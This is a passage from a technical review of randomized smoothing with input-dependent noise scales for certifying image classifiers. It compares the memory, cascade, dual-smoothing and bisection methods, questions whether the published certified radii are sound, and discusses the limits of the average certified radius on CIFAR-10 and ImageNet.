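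The memory's protection also depends on the order in which inputs arrive. A perturbed copy gets the clean original's answer only if the original arrived earlier, and an attacker normally sends just the perturbed copy. The system then tunes σ for that copy, returns the class predicted most often under the noise, and stores that class for nearby inputs that arrive later.

Súkeník and colleagues also raise two practical objections. The memory grows with every query, and all devices running the classifier must share it. Otherwise, one device may assign a different class to a point inside a ball that another has certified.

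Their strongest objection is that once the memory enforces the certificates, any radius would work, whether or not it comes from the formula. They estimate that each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could be given a radius of 4 or 5 without causing overlaps, while classifying with hardly any noise. Alfarra and colleagues anticipate a version of this argument and reply that large, arbitrary balls would capture later inputs of other classes and reduce accuracy.

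That reply would hold for a long enough stream of inputs, but the tests did not reach that point. In all their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping balls with different classes, which they attribute partly to the large distances between images. The memory therefore did not change any answer or radius, and the published figures would be the same without it. These experiments cannot be used to distinguish a well-founded radius from an arbitrary one, because no inputs were chosen to lie inside another input's ball.

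Wang and colleagues also store information at test time, in their case regions of constant σ. Each certified ball must lie within one region, so every perturbed copy inside it uses the same σ and the ordinary smoothing theorem applies. The guarantee therefore relies on the radius formula, unlike in the other method. The regions still depend on the order of the inputs, and Sun and colleagues point out that the system cannot process inputs in parallel. Restarting the system also creates new regions. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at a secure building, which would have to keep its regions for its whole working life to stop attackers from exploiting answers from an earlier session.

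### One noise scale per task, or a cascade

The simplest repair is to tune σ on separate data and then keep it constant for all inputs. The original guarantee then holds, with no memory or extra computation needed at test time. Kung and Chen accept that deployment may require a constant σ and say that their search can find one, but add that this may limit its practical use.

For tasks with only two classes, they suggest adapting σ to one of them. A system that only has to recognise cars, for example, could use a σ that suits cars. This is sound as long as every input gets that σ, whether or not it shows a car. Choosing σ from the predicted class would break the guarantee again, since a perturbation that changes the prediction would also change σ. A fixed σ also doesn't adapt to differences within the class, and the best σ varied widely between images of cars.

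Jeong and Shin (2024) instead arrange a few fixed noise scales in a cascade. The system tries the largest σ first and moves to a smaller one only if the input gets no certificate. It stores no inputs, so its answer does not depend on earlier queries. Sun and colleagues describe this cascade and use it as their main comparison.

A guarantee for such a cascade has to cover the rejected scales too. Suppose an image is classified as "cat" at σ = 0.5 after failing at σ = 1.0, where "dog" received 45% of the votes. A perturbation larger than Φ⁻¹(0.55), or about 0.13, might give "dog" a majority at σ = 1.0, and the cascade would stop there and answer "dog". The certified radius for "cat" is therefore at most 0.13, however clear the vote at σ = 0.5.

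Sun and colleagues criticise the cascade for often choosing too large a σ. Each extra stage also requires another certification. With 10,000 samples per stage, they measured 14, 28 and 42 seconds for inputs that needed one, two and three stages.

### A second smoothed classifier for the noise scale

The dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues starts from a simple observation. The noise scale doesn't have to be the same everywhere. It only has to be the same throughout the ball that one wants to certify. If σ(x) is constant within distance R_σ of an input, and the ordinary radius at that σ is R_c, then the deployed classifier gives the same answer at every point closer than

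min(R_σ, R_c).

Any perturbed copy within this distance gets the same σ as the original, so the ordinary theorem applies to it. Beyond that distance, σ may change by any amount. Sun and colleagues also provide a proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

The guarantee still needs a proof that σ is constant near the input. Formal verification could provide one for a network that predicts σ, but it requires too much computation on large networks. Sun and colleagues instead use randomized smoothing again. They treat the choice among a few noise scales as a classification problem and train a network, the estimator, to solve it. Smoothing the estimator with a fixed noise scale gives a predicted σ and a certified radius R_σ for that prediction.

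For each input, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Add noise of scale 1.0 to many copies of the input and let the estimator vote on which σ to use.
2. Certify the winning σ at failure probability α/2. This gives R_σ.
3. Smooth the image classifier with the winning σ and certify its answer at failure probability α/2. This gives R_c.
4. Return the class and the smaller radius.

The estimator's own noise scale is at least as large as the largest candidate, so its sample ceiling does not limit the result. Splitting α reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 with σ = 1, 100,000 samples and p near 0.99.

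In the example on a line, an estimator that predicts σ = 3 at 1.5 and σ = 0.25 at 0 must change its prediction somewhere between the two points. Its certified radius at 1.5 would therefore be less than 1.5, so the certificate would no longer reach 0 or make a false claim about it.

Sun and colleagues move the search for the best σ to training. They compute rough radii for each image from 100 samples at each candidate σ, and the estimator learns from these radii. They discard images that have no certificate at any candidate σ. An extra loss term penalises the estimator for changing its prediction between noisy copies of an image, which tends to enlarge R_σ. They then fine-tune the image classifier once with the predicted noise scales.

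Smoothing the search itself would avoid training an estimator, but certifying the result would require repeating the search on every noisy copy. A bisection search takes 7,000 forward passes, so 10,000 copies would take 70 million passes for one input. The estimator replaces each search with a single pass.

Building the labels took six hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 42 hours on 128 cards for ImageNet, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. At test time, certifying a CIFAR-10 input with 10,000 samples for each classifier took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 for the cascade.

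### Results of dual smoothing

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The dual method and the cascade choose among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The first four rows use the same pretrained denoiser and image classifier.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
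| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise their comparison with the cascade, in which the dual method, after fine-tuning, certifies 15.6% more images at radius 0.5 and 20.0% more at 0.75, in relative terms. The cascade has higher accuracy at radius 0. They also say the dual method performs well at both small and large radii, which no single σ can achieve.

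The comparison with fixed noise scales is less favourable. With the same networks, a fixed σ = 0.5 certifies more images than the dual method at every reported radius up to 1.5. At larger radii, where σ = 0.5 reaches its sample ceiling, σ = 1.0 does better than the dual method. Even with fine-tuning, the dual method certifies fewer images than σ = 0.5 does without it, at every radius in the table up to 1.25. The dual method offers a compromise in one classifier, certifying some images at 1.75 while losing much less accuracy at small radii than σ = 1.0 does.

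ImageNet shows the same pattern, with σ = 0.5 and 1.0 as candidates. At radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the fine-tuned dual method certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% of the images, and the cascade certified 55.8%, 41.0% and 30.8%. A fixed σ of 0.5 without fine-tuning certified more than either, at 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. At radius 2.0, the dual method certified 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for the cascade and 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.0.

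The second radius is a likely cause of these losses, because the estimator has to recognise the best σ under heavy noise, and an uncertain vote makes R_σ small however large R_c is. Results with different candidate lists support this explanation. On CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, adding σ = 0.75 to the three candidates lowered accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%. A finer list lets σ fit each image better, but it also makes neighbouring candidates harder to tell apart. Using only 0.25 and 0.5 raised accuracy at radius 0.5 to 48.4%, but no image was then certified at radius 1.75.

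### Why the impossibility result does not apply

In the dual method, σ may jump from 0.25 to 1.0 between nearby images, while Súkeník and colleagues allow changes of only a few per cent. The two results are compatible because their 2022 limits apply when x and x + δ use different noise scales, and the dual method never certifies such a pair. Its certified radius ends before the nearest point at which σ might change.

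The difference seems to depend more on the assumption that σ is locally constant than on the method of proof, which is the explanation Sun and colleagues give. Their proof uses the fact that the exact radius changes no faster than the input moves, whereas the 2022 analysis uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But when σ₀ equals σ₁, the worst-case ball in the 2022 analysis becomes a half-space again and gives the same radius. Súkeník and colleagues also distinguish their setting from methods with locally constant σ.

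An input close to where σ jumps can get only a small certified radius, even if both noise scales would return the same class with a near-unanimous vote.

### Are the published radii sound?

Súkeník and colleagues call the results of Chen and colleagues "scientifically invalid" because nothing in that method keeps σ constant around an input. They make the same criticism of the original version of gradient ascent and think the memory only partly fixes the problem.

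Kung and Chen take the milder view that the need for a constant σ is a limitation in deployment and does not undermine their method's soundness, because the method can be combined with the memory or used to set a constant σ. Both options are available, but in their main experiments they choose a separate σ for each test image and do not measure the effect of a constant σ or of query order. A deployment with one σ would be sound, but its radii would differ from the reported ones and would probably be smaller.

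Hong and colleagues argue that their own input-specific noise is sound without any repair. They generate a noise scale and a mean for every pixel from the clean input and hold them fixed for all perturbations during certification. In their view, the unsound methods are those whose noise also depends on the perturbation. They prove that the smoothed classifier with noise parameters σ(x) and μ(x) keeps its answer throughout the certified region. (The printed proof scales the image along with the noise, a slip that is easy to correct.)

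The theorem holds for that frozen classifier, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to the prediction algorithm, which gets its noise parameters from the generator before it counts votes. When the generator takes the image as input, an attacked image x + δ yields σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ), and the system has no clean copy from which to recover the original values. The noise parameters therefore depend on the perturbation even if δ doesn't appear in the generator's formula.

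The guarantee for a frozen σ would apply in practice if σ came from something the attacker could not alter, such as the identity of the camera or a trusted earlier photograph. The versions with one fixed noise pattern, or one set of parameters for a whole dataset, meet this condition, so they are sound. The version that generates noise for each image requires evidence that its parameters stay the same around that image. The dual method obtains this evidence by certifying the predicted σ.

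## What tuning the noise scale gains in practice

Kung and Chen compared four methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks: a fixed σ equal to the training value, their reproduction of gradient ascent, a 24-point grid search, and bisection. The table gives each method's average certified radius (ACR) at three training noise scales and its time per image.

| Method | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | Seconds per image |
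|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.538 | 6.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.310 | 0.448 | 0.540 | 7.39 |
| Grid search | 0.378 | 0.492 | 0.633 | 155.80 |
| Bisection | 0.400 | 0.509 | 0.658 | 6.96 |

Bisection raises ACR by 48%, 19% and 22% on the three networks, and gradient ascent by 15%, 4% and less than 1%.

Only the classifier in the first row could be deployed with its guarantee intact. The other rows describe a frozen-σ classifier, which keeps the σ chosen for the clean image even after an attacker changes it. So do the per-input results below, including those of Alfarra and colleagues, whose method keeps a memory of past inputs that never changed an answer or a radius in their tests. The results for the dual method of Sun and colleagues do describe a deployable classifier, but a constant σ of 0.5 did better at most radii up to 1.25.

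### Where the radius grows

Kung and Chen also report certified accuracy by radius, in per cent. The values fit the network trained at σ = 0.50.

| Radius r | Fixed σ | Gradient ascent | Grid search | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 44 | 51 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 34 | 42 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 23 | 30 | 31 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
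| 1.75 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

They attribute the gain from bisection mainly to exceeding the sample ceiling. That explanation fits the network trained at σ = 0.12, whose ceiling is 0.46, but not this one, whose ceiling is 1.90. Only about 6% of this network's increase in ACR lies beyond its ceiling. Most of the increase comes from radii below 1.25, where bisection finds a better σ for images that had a small certified radius or none.

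On 500 ImageNet images, bisection raised ACR from 0.477 to 0.541 (13%) for the network trained at σ = 0.25 and from 0.733 to 0.805 (10%) for the one trained at σ = 0.50. These gains are smaller than those on CIFAR-10.

Tuning σ can also be combined with training methods that enlarge the radius. The next table gives ACR on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with plain noise and with MACER, which adds the certified radius to the training objective. (The plain-noise values differ slightly from those in the first table.)

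| Training | Fixed σ | Gradient ascent | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, σ = 0.25 | 0.423 | 0.448 | 0.512 |
| MACER, σ = 0.25 | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.715 |
| Plain noise, σ = 0.50 | 0.534 | 0.540 | 0.662 |
| MACER, σ = 0.50 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.786 |

At σ = 0.25, bisection on the plain network achieves almost the same ACR as MACER with a fixed σ, without retraining. Bisection on the MACER network adds another 38%. The sample ceiling probably explains much of this larger gain. In measurements by Sun and colleagues, a MACER network with σ = 0.25 certified 41% of images at radius 0.75, close to the ceiling of 0.95. A larger σ raises this ceiling, so such images can be certified at larger radii.

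### How bisection can beat a grid

Bisection has a higher ACR than grid search on all three networks, even though the grid search uses 100,000 samples per candidate. Kung and Chen attribute this to bisection's efficiency, which allows a broader and more precise search.

Precision in choosing σ can't account for much of the 4% difference in ACR at training σ = 0.50. With 24 candidates between 0.25 and 1.00, the best σ is never more than 0.017 from a candidate, and in the example traced by hand earlier, an error of that size reduces the radius by less than 0.5%.

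The test images matter more, because Kung and Chen ran the grid on only 200 images to limit computation. Judging by the certified accuracies above, an average over 200 images has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the difference of 0.025 between the two methods. Their ablation is a fairer comparison because it used the same 200 images. They tried 20 combinations of search range and measuring step for bisection, and the best ACR was 0.644, against 0.633 for the grid. The main result of 0.658 must therefore come from different images.

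The ablation supports their point about the range. Seven of the 20 combinations beat the grid, and all seven searched up to σ = 1.2 or higher. The five whose range ended at 1.0 or below reached 0.619 to 0.625. The grid apparently stopped at 1.0, so the two methods perform about equally well over the same range, and bisection gains up to 2% from a wider one. Widening the range adds only about one step to bisection, whereas a grid needs proportionally more candidates.

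Alfarra and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about grid search. They gave grid search and gradient ascent 200 network evaluations each on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The grid covered σ from 0 to 1, with between one and ten samples per candidate, and every version of it did worse than leaving σ unchanged. With so few samples, one lucky noisy copy can make a large σ score higher than every sensible candidate. Gradient ascent avoided this partly because 100 steps hardly move σ. The experiment is a fair warning against tiny samples, but 200 evaluations are only 0.2% of what certification takes, so a grid search could use more.

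### Two sets of results for gradient ascent

Alfarra and colleagues report much larger gains from gradient ascent than Kung and Chen found in their reproduction. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises from 40.1% to 47.8% in the original and from 41% to 44% in the reproduction. The gains differ even more in ACR. For the original network trained at σ = 0.50, the area under the published accuracy curve grows from about 0.49 to 0.57 after 100 steps, while ACR in the reproduction rises from 0.538 to 0.540.

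The original figures are the best over all tested training noise scales and numbers of steps, K, but this explains little of the gap. The 47.8% comes from the network trained at σ = 0.25, with K = 600, but the network trained at σ = 0.50 reaches at least 46.6% at every tested K. The original method therefore gains at least six points on that network, compared with three in the reproduction.

A more likely reason is that Alfarra and colleagues used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, while Kung and Chen used one with 110 layers. Gradient ascent depends on how sharply the softmax scores change near a decision boundary, which can differ between two networks with similar accuracy. The implementations may also differ. The printed code contains small errors that anyone reproducing the method would have to fix, and Kung and Chen don't report their K or number of samples per step. If they used a small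 K, σ would have stayed close to its starting value.

Alfarra and colleagues also report that ACR rose by 0.193 on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy tables. The area under the curve grows by only about 0.04 to 0.08 for any one of their plain-noise networks with K = 100. Picking the best network separately for each image could give a larger figure, but they do not say they did this. The 0.193 figure should not be compared directly with Kung and Chen's ACR figures.

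### Accuracy lost to wrong classes

A larger average radius can come with lower accuracy, measured here as certified accuracy at radius 0. Chen and colleagues applied Insta-RS, their stepwise search, to five published networks.

| Network | Accuracy, fixed σ | Accuracy, Insta-RS | ACR, fixed σ | ACR, Insta-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain noise, σ = 0.50 | 66.8% | 57.6% | 0.555 | 0.634 |
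| CIFAR-10, MACER, σ = 1.00 | 45.0% | 46.4% | 0.793 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, σ = 1.00 | 46.4% | 47.5% | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| ImageNet, plain noise, σ = 1.00 | 44% | 32% | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| ImageNet, adversarial, σ = 1.00 | 40% | 39% | 1.003 | 1.056 |

On the fourth network, the search increases ACR by 3% but reduces the number of correctly classified images by more than a quarter. Certified accuracy falls at every reported radius up to 1.5 and rises beyond that, from 19% to 23% at radius 2.0 and from 11% to 20% at 3.0.

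The losses are the persistent misclassifications described earlier. Without the true label, the search can choose a σ that gives a wrong class the larger radius. The mistake is visible on a test set, where such an image counts as zero, but in use the larger certificate looks like an improvement.

The search range may explain why only some networks lose accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Insta-RS searches from σ = 0.25 to 1.00. It can therefore only keep or lower σ for the two networks trained at 1.00, and lowering σ makes images easier to recognise, but it can double σ for the network trained at 0.50. Chen and colleagues do not give the range for ImageNet, but the near doubling of accuracy at radius 3.0 suggests that the search went above 1.00.

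Alfarra and colleagues tuned what appears to be the same plain-noise ImageNet network by gradient ascent, and accuracy at radius 0 rose slightly, from 43.6% to about 45%. Saturated steps would have raised σ by at most 0.08, which left little room for the ascent to reach a different class. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent does lose accuracy, and at small radii the later steps lose more than they gain. For the network trained at σ = 0.25, going from K = 100 to K = 600 raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 47.5% to 47.8%, while accuracy at radius 0 falls from 73.2% to 68.1%.

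Kung and Chen's table starts at radius 0.25, so it does not show this loss for bisection. But bisection certifies 64% of images at that radius, so its accuracy at radius 0 must be at least 64%. Cohen and colleagues' network with the same training σ had an accuracy of 66% at radius 0, so the loss is probably small. Insta-RS may lose more because it also searches downwards from the largest σ, where some of the peaks it finds may belong to wrong classes.

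### Uneven effects across classes

Heavy noise affects some classes more than others. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies how a class's decision region shrinks as σ grows, using regions with simple shapes. For a cone-shaped region, the certified radius first rises with σ, then falls to zero, and it reaches zero at a smaller σ if the cone is narrow. The smoothed classifier then misclassifies inputs from that class, and the wrong answer may have a large certified radius. In the paper's experiments, ACR peaked at a σ between 0.50 and 1.00, and the paper attributes the subsequent fall to vanishing regions. Kung and Chen cite this work as their reason for not testing an ImageNet network trained at σ = 1.00.

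A search for the largest radius could make the imbalance worse if it moves images from narrow classes to noise scales at which the classifier predicts broad classes. Kung and Chen did not measure certified accuracy by class after per-input tuning. They tested their proposal for two-class tasks, such as "cat" or "not cat", with σ fixed at the average of the best values for that class, and those results are for classifiers that could be deployed.

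| Class | ACR at σ = 0.5 | ACR at the class's own σ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.317 | 0.457 | 44% |
| Cats | 0.250 | 0.337 | 35% |
| Deer | 0.217 | 0.302 | 39% |
| Trucks | 0.705 | 0.788 | 12% |

The weakest classes gain most in relative terms, although the gap between trucks and deer stays at about 0.49. Cars did not benefit because, according to Kung and Chen, the larger σ makes the classifier get some cars wrong, and those cars then have no certified radius. The average σ is a risky choice for a class whose best σ varies so much, and trying several constant values and comparing the resulting ACR would be better. The figures also appear to cover only images of the named class, so they do not measure how often the cat detector would mistake other animals for cats.

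### What the average radius hides

The ImageNet result for Insta-RS is an example of the bias towards easy inputs that Sun and colleagues criticise in ACR. To show that this bias matters in practice, they trained networks to exploit it. Partway through training, they discarded the images that were hard for the network, which were 20% of the training set at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and then concentrated on the easy ones. ACR rose to 0.760, compared with 0.562 for plain noise training and 0.757 for the best earlier method they tested, but accuracy at radius 0 was 59.3%, compared with 68.7% for plain noise training. Of the ten papers they reviewed that claimed the best results with customised networks, seven based the claim on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

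When σ varies between inputs, two networks can have nearly the same ACR but very different accuracy at a given radius. Chen and colleagues trained one network with their own method and another with the method of Wang and colleagues, then searched for σ in the same way for both at test time. ACR was 1.087 for the first network and 1.083 for the second, but accuracy at radius 0 was 70.1% for the first and 50.6% for the second. The second network certified more images from radius 1.5 upwards.

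The other comparison is with networks that use the same σ for every input. Sun and colleagues measured ACRs of 0.529, 0.680 and 0.760 for MACER networks with σ fixed at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 78.7% to 64.7% and 39.5%. The σ = 1.0 network is deployable and has a higher ACR than the 0.715 that Kung and Chen get by tuning the σ = 0.25 network, so ACR alone doesn't justify the search. Tuning is worthwhile if it preserves accuracy that a large fixed σ would lose, and only certified accuracy at each radius can show that.

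By that standard, Kung and Chen's result for the plain network at σ = 0.50 is a real gain for the frozen-σ classifier, because bisection matches or beats the fixed σ at every radius they report. On the plain ImageNet network, Insta-RS does worse at small radii and better at large ones.

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements for ACR. The first is the best certified accuracy at each radius over several values of σ, which is close to what Alfarra and colleagues report. No single classifier achieves all of these accuracies. The second is the distribution of p over the test set, from which anyone can work out the certified accuracy for a different number of samples. When σ varies between inputs, p alone no longer determines the radius, so one would have to publish both σ and p for every image. For example, an input with p = 0.9 has an exact radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0.
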